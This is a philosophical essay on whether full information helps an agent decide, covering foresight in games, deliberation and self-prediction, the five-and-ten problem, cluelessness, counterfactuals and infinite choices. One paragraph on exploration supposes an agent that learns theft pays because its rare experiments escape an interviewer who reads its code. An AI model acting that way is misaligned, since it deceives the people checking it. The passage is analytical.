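In *Superior Beings* (1983), the political scientist Steven Brams argued that being able to foresee what others will do can be a disadvantage. One of his examples is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and each wants the other to swerve.

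Two dams that hold back the same lake create a similar game. Each dam's controller wants the other to open its gates, because opening them floods farmland downstream. Both valleys suffer minor damage if both controllers open their gates, and both dams collapse if neither does. The table ranks the outcomes for each controller from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the foreseeing controller's rank first.

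| | Rival opens | Rival stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseer opens | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Foreseer stays shut | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the foreseer always knows what the rival will do, and the rival knows this. If the rival is going to open its gates, the foreseer does best to keep its own shut, which leaves the rival with 2. If the rival is going to stay shut, the foreseer does best to open, because 2 is better than 1, and the rival gets 4. The rival therefore stays shut, and the foreseer opens and gets 2. If neither could foresee the other's move, they might both have opened their gates and got 3 each.

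Foresight has the same effect here as moving second, after the rival has publicly committed. Foresight does harm only because the rival knows about it. If the ability were secret, the foreseer could wait when its rival intended to open, and get 4.

The argument also depends on how the rival reasons. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is never wrong, and the rival's position is like that of the player. An evidential decision theorist in the rival's place would stay shut, because it would treat staying shut as proof that the foreseer will open. Causal decision theory instead rates an act by what it would bring about. If the foreseer has already made its forecast and acted on it, the rival can't change what the foreseer has done.

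If we treat the ranks as amounts of value, and *q* is the probability that the foreseer opens, staying shut is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* to the rival, and opening is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. A causal decision theorist should stay shut only if *q* is above ½. If the rival expects to stay shut, it will expect the foreseer to open, so staying shut is better. If it expects to open, it will expect the foreseer to stay shut, so opening is better. Causal decision theory allows either result, so the foreseer is not certain to lose.

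Another reply is that the foreseer should choose a policy before it makes any forecast. It could announce that it will do whatever it foresees the rival doing. The rival would then get 3 by opening and 1 by staying shut, so it would open, and both would get 3. If the foreseer instead announced that it would always stay shut, it could get 4, because the rival would open to get 2 rather than 1.

These policies work only if the rival believes them. If the rival keeps its gates shut anyway, the foreseer knows that it must either open its own gates or let both dams collapse. An agent that always chooses the act with the best consequences will open them, so a rival that knows this has no reason to believe the threat.

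## Choosing when you already know what you will do

If the dam's controller foresees everything, it also foresees which lever it will pull. Suppose the storm will break over the western valley, so that releasing water east will kill nobody and releasing it west will kill 100 people. If the controller is already certain at noon that it will release the water east at six, it is unclear what it has left to decide. Some philosophers conclude that an agent that knew all its future acts could not deliberate about any of them. If they are right, full information that includes the agent's own acts might prevent it from choosing well.

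### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Immanuel Kant held that practical reasoning must proceed "under the idea of freedom". The American philosopher Isaac Levi summed up a related view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that while agents are choosing between acts, they should not believe they will do a particular one, or even assign it a probability. They may still predict their later choices.

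Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends this with an argument about bets. Suppose the controller prefers releasing east, and someone offers it a bet that pays $100 if it does. The controller can take the bet and then release east, so it should be willing to pay any price up to $100 for the bet. If the price an agent will pay measures how probable it thinks an event is, the controller must be certain that it will release east. But Levi thinks an act that an agent is certain it won't do is not one of its options. That leaves the controller with only one option, so the advice to choose the best option rules nothing out. Levi wants principles of choice to rule out some of an agent's options, so he concludes that agents should not assign probabilities to the acts they are choosing between.

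In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz objects that being willing to take the bet together with the act is different from being willing to take the bet alone. A controller that doubted it would follow through should pay less than $100. Levi replies that his case leaves no room for such doubts, because the controller has the power both to take the bet and to release east.

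In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek rejects the assumption that betting prices always measure belief. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for it. He also distinguishes being certain that you won't do something from being unable to do it. A diner can be certain that he won't order a shot of petrol, even if it is on the menu and he could order it. This distinction seems correct, and it means that a controller that is certain it will release east can still have the option of releasing west.

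In *The Incompatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action* (1994), the philosopher Tomis Kapitan reached a conclusion like Levi's from the psychology of intention. He argues that nobody intends to do something without first feeling that it will take effort, that the effort might succeed, and that it is still open whether they will make the effort. An omniscient being would already know whether it was going to make the effort, so Kapitan concludes that it could not act intentionally. David Hunt notes that Richard Taylor and Richard La Croix had also applied similar reasoning to God.

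### Baker's argument

In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* (2016), Derek Baker uses this idea against theories, such as Michael Smith's, that explain a person's reasons by what an omniscient and perfectly rational version of her would choose. His argument has three premises.

1. A perfectly rational agent that knows it will do something cannot deliberate about whether to do it.
2. Every perfectly rational agent can deliberate about some possible act.
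3. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible act, whether it will do it.

It follows that perfectly rational omniscient agents are impossible.

Baker revises the argument twice to meet objections. One objection is that people often know what they will do because they have deliberated. Someone who has decided to mow the lawn, for example, can know that she will mow it because she has decided to. Baker calls this deliberative knowledge and agrees that it does not undermine deliberation. Non-deliberative knowledge comes from other sources, such as brain scans, oracles or psychological laws. If someone knows from the state of her brain and the laws of nature that she will do something, it is hard to see the point of her deliberating about it. Baker therefore limits his premises to non-deliberative knowledge. He reaches the same conclusion, because an omniscient agent would have this kind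 of knowledge of all its acts.

The other objection is that knowledge can fall short of certainty. A writer may know from experience that she won't finish a paper without a deadline. She should still think about the reasons for finishing it, because this time thinking about them might be the first step toward finishing. Baker therefore replaces knowledge with certainty in the argument. An omniscient agent would be certain of everything it knew, because it would know that it was omniscient and that any evidence against its beliefs was misleading.

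The premise that every perfectly rational agent can deliberate is also open to question. Peter Railton argues that conscious deliberation is a safeguard for when our unreflective responses to reasons go wrong. An agent whose responses never went wrong would not need it. Hájek quotes Robert Stalnaker's similar remark that a logically omniscient agent does not need to work out what to do. Baker replies that a perfectly rational agent must at least be able to deliberate. He adds that Smith can't give up this requirement, because Smith's theory requires an ideal agent's desires to survive informed reflection.

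Baker's reply is stronger against Smith than against the inference about a perfectly informed AI. To act well, an AI has to respond to the reasons for and against each option, but it doesn't have to start out ignorant and work toward an answer. A logically omniscient controller could see at once that releasing east would save 100 people, and could release east for that reason, whether or not we call this deliberation.

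### The charge of fatalism

Baker reports an objection that Hunt made to Kapitan. The fact that I will do something doesn't imply that I can't avoid doing it. Hunt therefore asks why a rational agent that believes it will do something should also have to believe, as a fatalist would, that it can't do anything else.

Baker answers with a proof that fatalism would be true of an omniscient, perfectly rational agent. Here is the proof applied to the controller at noon.

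1. The controller is certain that it will release east, and that it will do so by deciding to.
2. This certainty comes from facts about physics and psychology rather than from a decision, and no new evidence could weaken it. The controller therefore can't choose to give it up.
3. A perfectly rational agent can't decide to release west while it is certain that it will release east.
4. The controller therefore can't decide to release west.
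5. Apart from luck, the water will go west only if the controller decides to send it there. Releasing east is therefore inevitable for the controller.

Erik Carlson pointed out that someone can have outside evidence of what she will do and also believe that her deliberation will cause her to do it. Baker agrees, but says it is still unclear how deliberating could be rational when one already knows the conclusion.

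In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes outcomes that are certain from outcomes that are "impervious to your efforts". A person with a genetic condition might have a 30% chance of developing a fatal illness whatever she does. The outcome is uncertain, but there is no point in trying to decide it. By contrast, someone may be certain that she will marry her partner because she is certain that she will decide to. It would be unreasonable for her to skip the decision just because she already knows the result.

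Another of Hieronymi's cases bears on Baker's revised premise. A woman is thinking about adopting a child. A friend who knows her well is confident that she will, and because the woman trusts the friend, she becomes confident too. But she has not yet decided, because she doesn't see the reasons the way her friend predicts she will. As she comes to see them that way, her trust in the prediction grows. Her confidence is non-deliberative in Baker's sense, but it doesn't stop her from deliberating. Baker could reply that the woman is not absolutely certain, but nothing in the case suggests that certainty would require her to stop thinking about the child.

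Even if Baker's proof is correct, an act can be inevitable in his sense and still result from the agent's reasons. Suppose the controller is going to release east because it cares about the people in the west. An accurate forecast has to account for that concern, and might have been different if the controller had cared about something else. The forecast therefore gives the controller no reason to stop comparing the options.

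This answer works less well when the reasons are evenly balanced. If exactly ten people would die in either valley, the controller can't work out what it will do by comparing deaths. *Omniprescience and serious deliberation* examines an argument about a being that always believes every truth, including truths about the future. According to the argument, such a being could not try to choose between acts once it knew that its reasons did not conclusively favor any of them. The paper objects, roughly, that the argument depends on the disputed claim that such complete foreknowledge is incompatible with freedom.

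### Five dollars or ten

Self-knowledge can still spoil a choice if the agent reasons badly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent cares only about money, so it should take the $10.

One difficulty arises as soon as the agent is certain that it will not take the $10. The usual formula for the probability of a result, given that the agent takes the $10, is

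P(result | take $10) = P(result and take $10) / P(take $10) = 0/0,

which is undefined. Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by this formula, which would allow them to have values even here. But this doesn't guarantee that the values will be sensible.

A greater difficulty affects agents that reason by proof. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that has access to its own code and the code of its world. The world pays out whatever amount the program takes. The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "If I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*." If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes 5. If it finds no such proof in time, it takes 10.

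If the program searches for long enough, it will always take 5, even though it looks certain to take 10. The reason involves a statement we can call S: "If the program takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0."

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. Given enough time, the program will find it.
2. Because 5 is greater than 0, the program will then take 5.
3. The world will pay 5, so the first half of S is true.
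4. The program will not take 10. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof of S, S is true. The program can prove this by applying steps 1 to 4 to its own code.
6. According to Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of S, S is true" can also prove S.
7. The program therefore proves S and takes 5.

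Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". The program has not proved anything false, but "If the program takes 10, it gets 0" is true only because the program does not take 10. To choose well, it needs the counterfactual that it would have received 10 if it had taken 10. Further thought won't correct the mistake, because taking 5 makes the statement true. Similarly, a controller that reasoned by proof could prove that if it releases water east, everyone dies, and then drown the western valley.

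Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. In one, the program looks for short proofs first and takes whichever amount the first proof favors. In the simple case it would take 10, because it is very easy to prove that each choice pays its own amount. But if the world's code is more complicated, this proof gets longer while the spurious proof stays about the same length, so the program may find the spurious one first.

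Another idea is to make the agent slightly unsure what it will do, since its hardware might fail. This avoids dividing by zero, but the agent may still have absurd expectations. Suppose it always takes the left path, and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would expect going right to be a disaster, because it would be malfunctioning if it did so. It might avoid the right-hand path for this reason alone, even if that path is better.

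Engineers can also make the agent try every act occasionally, so that it learns what each one leads to. The agent must not be able to predict when it will do this. One way to ensure this is to make it choose differently whenever it becomes too sure what it will do. But the results of these experiments can mislead the agent. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. If it steals only as a rare experiment, the interviewer may fail to predict the theft or may overlook it, so the agent may learn that stealing is profitable. If it planned to steal regularly, the interviewer would see this and not hire it.

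Experiments can also harm people. If the controller released west in 1% of storms like this one to see what happened, it would kill an average of one person per storm, and it would no longer always do what is best.

If full information includes counterfactuals, a perfectly informed agent in the five-and-ten problem already knows that taking the $10 would pay $10, so the problem does not show that such an agent would take the $5. The difficulty is how an agent could obtain this knowledge. A program can have the complete code of itself and its world, and enough time to search for proofs, and still not find the counterfactual it needs. People easily take the $10, even when they know in advance that they will. Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that human decision-making does something here "that we don't yet understand".

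### Professor Procrastinate

Sometimes an agent needs to predict its own later acts to choose well now. The standard example comes from *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986) by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate, the best person for the job, to review a book. If he accepts, he will be able to write the review, but he will keep putting it off and never do it. The values in the table are illustrative.

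| What the professor does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines, so that someone else writes it | 5 |
| Accepts and never writes it | 0 |

If the professor thinks he would write the review with probability *w*, accepting has an expected value of 10*w*. This is higher than 5 only if *w* is above ½. If he is perfectly informed, he knows that *w* is 0.

Philosophers disagree about what he ought to do even when he knows this. Actualists believe that whether he ought to accept depends on what would actually happen if he did. Accepting would lead to an outcome worth 0 and declining to one worth 5, so they conclude that he ought to decline. Possibilists believe that he ought to do his part in the best course of action open to him, which is to accept and write the review, so they conclude that he ought to accept. Both sides agree on the facts, including that he could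 write the review. More information about the professor would not settle the disagreement, because the two sides differ over which of these facts matter morally.

The main objection to possibilism is that a professor who accepts, as possibilism requires, will bring about the worst outcome. A possibilist can reply that he ought to accept and write, so the bad result comes from his not writing, but the professor already knows when he accepts that he won't write.

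Actualism has an odd consequence of its own, which Jackson and Pargetter accept. The professor ought to accept and write, since that is the best thing he could do, yet he ought not to accept. Critics also object that actualism lets people use their own faults as excuses. Suppose the controller could save everyone by holding the water now and opening a spillway at midnight. But it knows that it will keep the spillway shut to protect its owner's turbines, and 100 people will die. If it releases the water now, ten will die. According to actualism, it ought to release the water now, even though it could save everyone. An actualist can reply that ten deaths are better than 100, and that we can still blame the controller for caring too much about turbines.

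*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) defends a position between these. Imperfect agents are responsible for managing their own predictable failings, so they may take them into account when they choose. But what it would be right for them to do if they were fully rational, virtuous and strong-willed still matters. On this view, the professor might be right to decline while still having a reason to become someone who could accept.

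The professor and the controller both know the best course of action and could follow it, but neither will, whether actualism or possibilism is correct. Foresight can help them avoid the worst outcome, but they would have to be willing to do the later act to achieve the best one.

### Whether a perfectly informed agent needs a gap in its knowledge

We might try to protect an agent's ability to choose by keeping it from knowing what it will decide. Many theists have assumed that God must lack this kind of knowledge, although Pendergraft argues in *Against deliberation restrictions* that they should not have taken this for granted. An agent might also lack this knowledge even if nobody withholds it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that full information about a free agent and its situation may sometimes not be enough to predict what it will do, even if it does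 not choose at random.

It would be hard for an agent to know everything about the world except what it will do. Baker points out that an agent's acts follow from many other facts, such as the laws of nature and the present state of its brain. To be ignorant of its own act, it would have to be ignorant of some of these facts or fail to draw an obvious conclusion from them. A logically omniscient agent would always draw the conclusion. Demski and Garrabrant note that if such an agent knows its own code, it should also know what it will do.

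Hájek shows how this ignorance would spread to other beliefs. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he is not allowed to assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to his wife worrying either. Similarly, if the controller knows that an empty mill will flood if and only if the controller releases water east, it would have to suspend judgment about whether the mill will flood.

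Rabinowicz describes a milder version, in which the agent keeps the prediction but doesn't use it when choosing. Baker objects that it is rational to set information aside only if it is irrelevant or misleading. Smith can't call the prediction irrelevant, because his theory uses the ideal agent's choices to explain what counts as a reason. But Baker allows that this objection may not apply to a theory about morality alone, which can rely on an independent standard of what is relevant.

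By such a standard, the controller has a good reason to set the prediction aside. Wolfgang Spohn argued that a decision depends on what each act would lead to and how good those results would be, not on how probable the act is. The controller knows that releasing water east would flood an empty mill and that releasing it west would kill 100 people. Its certainty that it will release east adds nothing to the case for doing so, so it loses nothing morally by setting that certainty aside while it compares the two.

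A wider gap could lead to bad choices. If the professor ignored every prediction about his own behavior, he might accept the review and end up with 0 instead of 5. In Baker's example, the only way to defeat an army of baby-torturing demons is to drink a potion that makes the drinker an ideal agent. An adviser who did not know what she would do as an ideal agent could not say whether to drink it, because for all she knew, she would join the demons. According to Rabinowicz, most philosophers who think deliberation crowds out prediction apply this only to the present choice, so on their view the professor can still predict whether he will write the review.

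A perfectly informed agent can therefore know what it will do and still choose. But it must choose because of what its options would lead to, not because it has foreseen its choice. If it did whatever it foresaw itself doing, any forecast could come true, as with the residents who do whatever they are forecast to do. Such a controller could release west because it foresaw that it would, and 100 people would die even though its forecast was correct.

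## Long-run consequences and what would have happened otherwise

Deaths in the valley are only the first consequences of what the dam's controller does. A consequentialist who counts every effect must also count what the survivors, their descendants and everyone they meet will do over the following centuries. Nobody can trace all these effects, even for an ordinary act. Some philosophers also think there are no facts about what would have happened if a different option had been chosen.

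### How small acts change who is born

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves gives the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them are in slightly different places than they would have been, so they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few seconds very probably changes which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. That child will do different things from the one who would otherwise have been born, and will have different children.

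The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that the effects of an act fade with time, like ripples on a pond, and G. E. Moore had suggested something similar in 1903. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identities depend on the act grows with each generation. The difference between what one child does in a lifetime and what another would have done usually matters more than whether an old lady got help crossing a road. Similarly, if the controller sounds its siren at 6:01 instead of 6:00, different people will live in the valley a century later, even if nobody drowns.

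### Lenman's argument

James Lenman turned this into an objection to consequentialism in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). In his example, someone in the distant past saves a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, saving her may have been wrong, for reasons nobody alive at the time could have discovered. *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a 2009 MIT course handout, sets out the argument in steps, which we shorten as follows.

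1. Acts that affect who is born, directly or indirectly, usually have massive effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important acts are of this kind, and so are a very large number of trivial ones. Their foreseeable effects are a tiny part of the total.
3. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
4. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether such acts are right.
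5. When Hitler began the Holocaust, he affected who would be born on an enormous scale. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly tell whether he acted wrongly.
6. But we obviously can tell, so consequentialism is false.

A common reply is that a standard of rightness need not be usable as a guide. The winning lottery ticket is the one whose number comes up, and this standard is correct even though it doesn't help anyone choose a ticket. Likewise, the best consequences could make an act right even if people do better by following simple rules. This answers the complaint that consequentialism gives no guidance, but it doesn't answer steps 5 and 6, which concern whether we can recognise a past act as wrong.

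Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that Lenman's objection should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in a world independent of our minds. If there is such a world, we could be wrong about all of it, but few people conclude that it doesn't exist. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a sceptic usually relies on the bare possibility that we are mistaken, while Lenman relies on a plausible account of how conception works.

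The MIT handout also considers a narrower idea of consequences, in which another person's voluntary act breaks the causal chain. Hitler's crimes would then not be a consequence of saving his ancestor. But consequentialists usually care about what they can prevent or bring about, whoever else is involved. Our reasons to relieve a famine, for example, do not seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused it.

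### A million small effects

The unforeseen effects of an act generally don't cancel out, though consequentialists might hope they do. Suppose that helping the old lady has a foreseeable advantage of 10 over walking on, and that its unforeseen effects are independent, each equally likely to be a gain or a loss of 1. Their average total is 0, so the expected advantage of helping is still 10. But as Greaves points out in her lecture slides, the average size of the total, whether gain or loss, is far from 0. For a large number *n* of effects, it is about √(2*n*/π), which grows with *n*.

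| Number of unforeseen effects | Average size of their total | Chance that helping turns out better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 53.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 50.4% |

With a million effects, the standard deviation of the total is √1,000,000 = 1,000, and an advantage of 10 is only a hundredth of that. Helping is the better bet, but the chance that it turns out better is barely above 50%.

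An agent that could see all million effects in advance would help only when the total, including the foreseeable advantage of 10, was positive. On average it would gain about 404 compared with never helping, while someone who always helped would gain 10. The information would therefore be worth about 394, nearly 40 times the foreseeable advantage.

But this agent would leave the old lady at the side of the road in almost half of all cases, and its behavior would look random or callous to anyone without its information. A controller that flooded ten houses to benefit people living 300 years from now might be right by the consequentialist standard, but the people in the valley couldn't check whether it was.

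Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, uses statistics to argue that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and so can guide us, even if we can't foresee what a single act will do. Suppose people help in 40,000 cases, each with a foreseeable advantage of 10 and independent unforeseen effects with a standard deviation of 1,000. The foreseeable advantages add up to 400,000. The standard deviation of the total unforeseen effects grows only with the square root of the number of cases, to 1,000 × √40,000 = 200,000. The total advantage is twice this standard deviation, so the policy as a whole turns out better about 97.7% of the time.

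This calculation works only if the effects behave as if they follow a stable probability distribution. Burch-Brown says this happens with dice and the climate, where many small influences cancel out, but she admits that it is hard to specify when it will. Even if the policy succeeds, each single act still has only a 50.4% chance of turning out better. She is more doubtful about the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that cluelessness undermines only small acts, because larger acts may have correspondingly larger hidden effects.

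### Simple and complex cluelessness

Agents who can't see the million effects can still compare expected values. Lenman objects that this requires a principle of indifference, that we should give equal probabilities to possibilities when our evidence favors none of them. In its general form, this principle leads to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and we know nothing about its color. The probability that it is red is ½ if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but ⅕ if they are red, green, blue, yellow and some other color.

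Greaves accepts that the general principle is false but thinks some restricted version must be true. For example, someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should not be 90% confident it will land heads. Statisticians also rely on a form of indifference when they interpret medical trials. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves concludes that we should give the two stories equal probabilities, so they cancel out in the expected value, though the actual effects will not. She calls this "simple" cluelessness and thinks it is not a problem for decision-making. The MIT handout adds that a life does not become less valuable because other lives are at stake. In the example, the foreseeable advantage is still worth 10 even though the unforeseen effects are probably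 much larger.

"Complex" cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect good long-run effects and different reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets to protect children from malaria. The usual estimates count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving them also affects the size of the population, because they may later have children and because parents may have fewer children when more survive. The total effect on other people may be larger than the benefit to the children, and it could be good or bad. The arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few, so we can't simply treat good and bad effects as equally likely.

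Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct benefit of giving is 10 and the effects through population size are worth either +50 or −50. If *p* is the probability that those effects are good, the expected value is 10 + 50*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 40, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.4. If the evidence supports only a range of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected value could be anything from −10 to 20. Greaves tentatively suggests that in such cases there may be no definite answer about whether giving is permissible. She also notes that choosing a job or a degree has the same structure, and most people make those choices without paralysis.

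An agent with full information would know how many people would live after each choice and how their lives would go, but not necessarily whether a larger population is better than a smaller and happier one, because that is partly a moral question.

### Acts that never happen

All of this assumes that there is a fact about what would have followed from each option. Greaves makes this assumption explicitly, at least for a deterministic world and a sufficiently precise description of the act. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that there usually is no such fact. Where there is none, there is nothing to know about the long-run consequences of an act that was never done, so nobody is ignorant of them.

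His target, like Lenman's, is objective consequentialism, which judges acts by their actual consequences. Suppose you help the old lady when you could have gone to the pub. Going to the pub has no consequences, because you didn't go. Objective consequentialists therefore need counterfactuals about what would have happened if you had gone.

Hájek thinks that these counterfactuals are not true if the world contains real chance. The first coin that someone would have tossed after you arrived might have landed either way, so it is not true that it would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails. Hájek calls both claims false, while followers of Robert Stalnaker call them indeterminate. Chance would also have affected which sperm reached an egg, and history after your visit to the pub would have depended on countless events like these.

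Determinism doesn't settle what would have happened if you had gone to the pub, because there are many ways to go. You could have arrived 17 milliseconds after a given second, or 18, and one arrival time might have led to a far better century than the other. Supposing that you had gone to the pub doesn't specify when you would have arrived.

A consequentialist could respond by evaluating acts described down to the millisecond. Hájek objects that people are too clumsy to choose between such acts. Even if God told you which millisecond would lead to the saints, you couldn't time your arrival that precisely. Clumsiness is a separate problem from cluelessness, and information doesn't solve it. A computer that controls a gate is less clumsy than a person walking to a pub, since it can send its signal at a chosen millisecond. But it can't choose the exact path of every drop of water, and chaos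 can amplify differences that are too small for it to control.

Hájek adds that even a perfectly precise description of your visit leaves out nearly everything else in the world, which also helps determine the future. It seems natural to assume that everything else would have stayed as it was. For instance, if you decline a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, most people would say you would have won if you had taken it. By the same reasoning, if the storm breaks in the east, it would have broken there whichever lever the controller pulled.

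Hájek doubts that we can keep the rest of the world fixed in this way. Every act slightly disturbs the electromagnetic field around it, so an act affects far more than we normally suppose. And if determinism is true, you could have acted differently only if the past had been different, all the way back to the Big Bang, or if something had broken a law of nature. Either could have happened in many ways, leading to different later histories. His argument is convincing for effects centuries away, but less so for a storm about to break, because such a tiny disturbance would have had almost no time to grow.

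Some philosophers, whom Hájek calls counterfactists, believe that for every supposition there is one complete way the world would have gone. They point out that "this coin will land heads" can be true before the toss, even though the result is a matter of chance. If so, "this coin would have landed heads" could be true of a coin that nobody tosses. Hájek takes this view seriously but rejects it. He replies that the result of a real toss makes the prediction true, but nothing that ever happens makes the claim about the untossed coin true, so counterfactists have to add a special fact for each of infinitely many suppositions. If they are right, the long-run comparison exists, but Laplace's demon still could not calculate it from the laws and the state of the world. An agent would have to know these extra facts directly.

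Rough claims about the near future are easier to defend. If releasing water to the west would have flooded an inhabited valley, the exact way the gate opened would have made no difference. Hájek thinks that most such claims are strictly false, since something unexpected might have intervened, but he admits that his view conflicts with common sense. The missing facts therefore matter most for a theory that counts effects until the end of time. Other moral theories share the problem to the extent that they give weight to distant consequences.

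### The best prospect and the best result

Hájek's main example against relying on counterfactuals involves short-term consequences. A psychopath connects a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. It is not true that billions of people would die if he did this, because the coin might land tails. A theory that judges acts only by what would happen therefore fails to explain why the act is so wrong. Counting exposure to risk as a harm would still leave out the deaths themselves.

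His solution is to rank acts by expected value, calculated with their true chances of leading to each outcome instead of the agent's beliefs. The objectively right act is the one that ranks highest. Acts that nobody performs have no consequences, but there are still chances of what would follow from them. For example, if you go to the pub, the chance that a coin tossed there lands heads is ½, whether or not you actually go. Chances are also much less sensitive to small differences in timing. Hájek compares them to a board on which balls bounce down through rows of pegs. Anyone can predict that moving the release point to the left will shift the whole pile to the left, even though nobody can predict where one ball will land.

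This requires chances between 0 and 1 even if the world is deterministic. Hájek points to accounts of chance that allow this, including some based on statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. A critic could object that a being that knew the exact position of every particle would have no use for these chances. But if the being can choose only to open the gate, and not exactly how the water moves, its option covers many exact histories, and it needs some way to weigh them.

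The chance-based standard differs on what an agent objectively ought to do. Suppose that if the controller holds the water, exactly ten people will die. If it releases the water, a quantum event has a 5% chance of jamming a gate and killing 100 people; otherwise nobody will die. Releasing has an expected toll of 0.05 × 100 = 5 deaths, so by this standard it is the right act. Over 1,000 such storms, always releasing would kill about 5,000 people and always holding would kill 10,000. But in about one storm in twenty, 100 people would drown even though the controller had done the right thing.

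Hare (2011) argues in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter* that two ideas about what you ought to do can require different acts. One is that you ought to do what an omniscient, rational being with appropriate interests would want you to do. The other is that you ought to do what there is most reason to do. These conflict in the dam case if the controller releases the water and the gate jams. A being that knew this would happen, and cared about the valley, would have wanted the controller to hold it back. But given the chances, the controller had more reason to release it.

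Suppose the controller holds and ten people die. If Hájek is right, there is no fact about whether the gate would have jammed, so even an omniscient being could not know that a release would have saved them. The controller's mistake was to choose the worse prospect. Hare makes a similar point about a wheel of fortune with alternating red and black sectors. The result depends on the exact force of the spin, which "if you had spun the wheel" does not specify, so there is no fact about which color you would have got.

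Hindsight makes such cases confusing. In an example from *Counterfactualism Handout*, I can bet on a fair coin, which someone will flip only if I accept. I accept and lose, so it seems clear that I should have refused. But if I had refused, nobody would have flipped the coin, and it is disputed whether it would still have been true that I would have lost by accepting. According to an objection discussed in the handout, the probability of this is only ½, while the handout defends a probability of 1.

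Knowing the actual future would not reveal what would have happened under a different choice. If the controller foresees that it will hold the water and ten people will die, it still knows only that a release would have had a 95% chance of working, not whether it would have worked. If it foresees that it will release the water and the gate will jam, then 100 people will drown, even though no other option offered the valley a better chance.

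## Choices in which no option is best

Leaving aside Hájek's doubts about whether there are facts about what each option would lead to, an agent can know all of these facts and still have no best option. This can happen when for every option there is a better one, when two options have no ranking, when every option is wrong, or when plausible standards for ranking outcomes contradict each other. Ties don't cause this problem. If releasing water east and releasing it west are equally good and holding it is worse, the dam's controller does the best it can by choosing either release.

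### Wine that keeps improving

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the American philosopher John Pollock posed in 1983. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine gets better forever. Pollock asked when its owner should drink it.

Suppose an immortal person owns a bottle of wine that is worth *n* after *n* years. Drinking it in any given year is worse than drinking it a year later, so no year is best. Never drinking it is worth 0, which is worst of all. The owner already knows what the wine will be worth in every year, so more information would not help.

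In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that when no option is best, the question "What should I do?" has no single answer. In one of their examples, God lets someone choose to live any finite number of years. Suppose a life of *n* years is worth 100 − 100/*n*. The value never reaches 100, but a thousand years is worth 99.9, so choosing a very large number is good advice. If every extra year is worth as much as the one before, there is no upper limit to get close to, and we can say only that two years is better than one, three is better than two, and so on.

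A common reply is that the agent should satisfice, which means choosing an option that is good enough. The owner might decide that 50-year-old wine is good enough and drink it then. This is sensible and avoids the worst result, but the threshold is arbitrary. It also isn't the best choice, because she would have had better wine and lost nothing by waiting until year 51.

### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a case in which a series of apparently good choices ends in disaster. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible.

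Satan advises her to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, taking piece 1 gives her more apple and she can still stay in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave anyway, and piece 1 is some consolation. Either way, she is better off taking it. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

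Each piece is worth taking whatever Eve does about the rest, but if she has to choose all her pieces at once, it doesn't follow that she should take them all. It would follow if the apple had finitely many pieces and there were no penalty, because some combination of pieces would then be best, and it would have to include every piece. Here no combination is best. Taking a million pieces, for example, is worse than taking a million and one, and taking all of them is worse than taking none.

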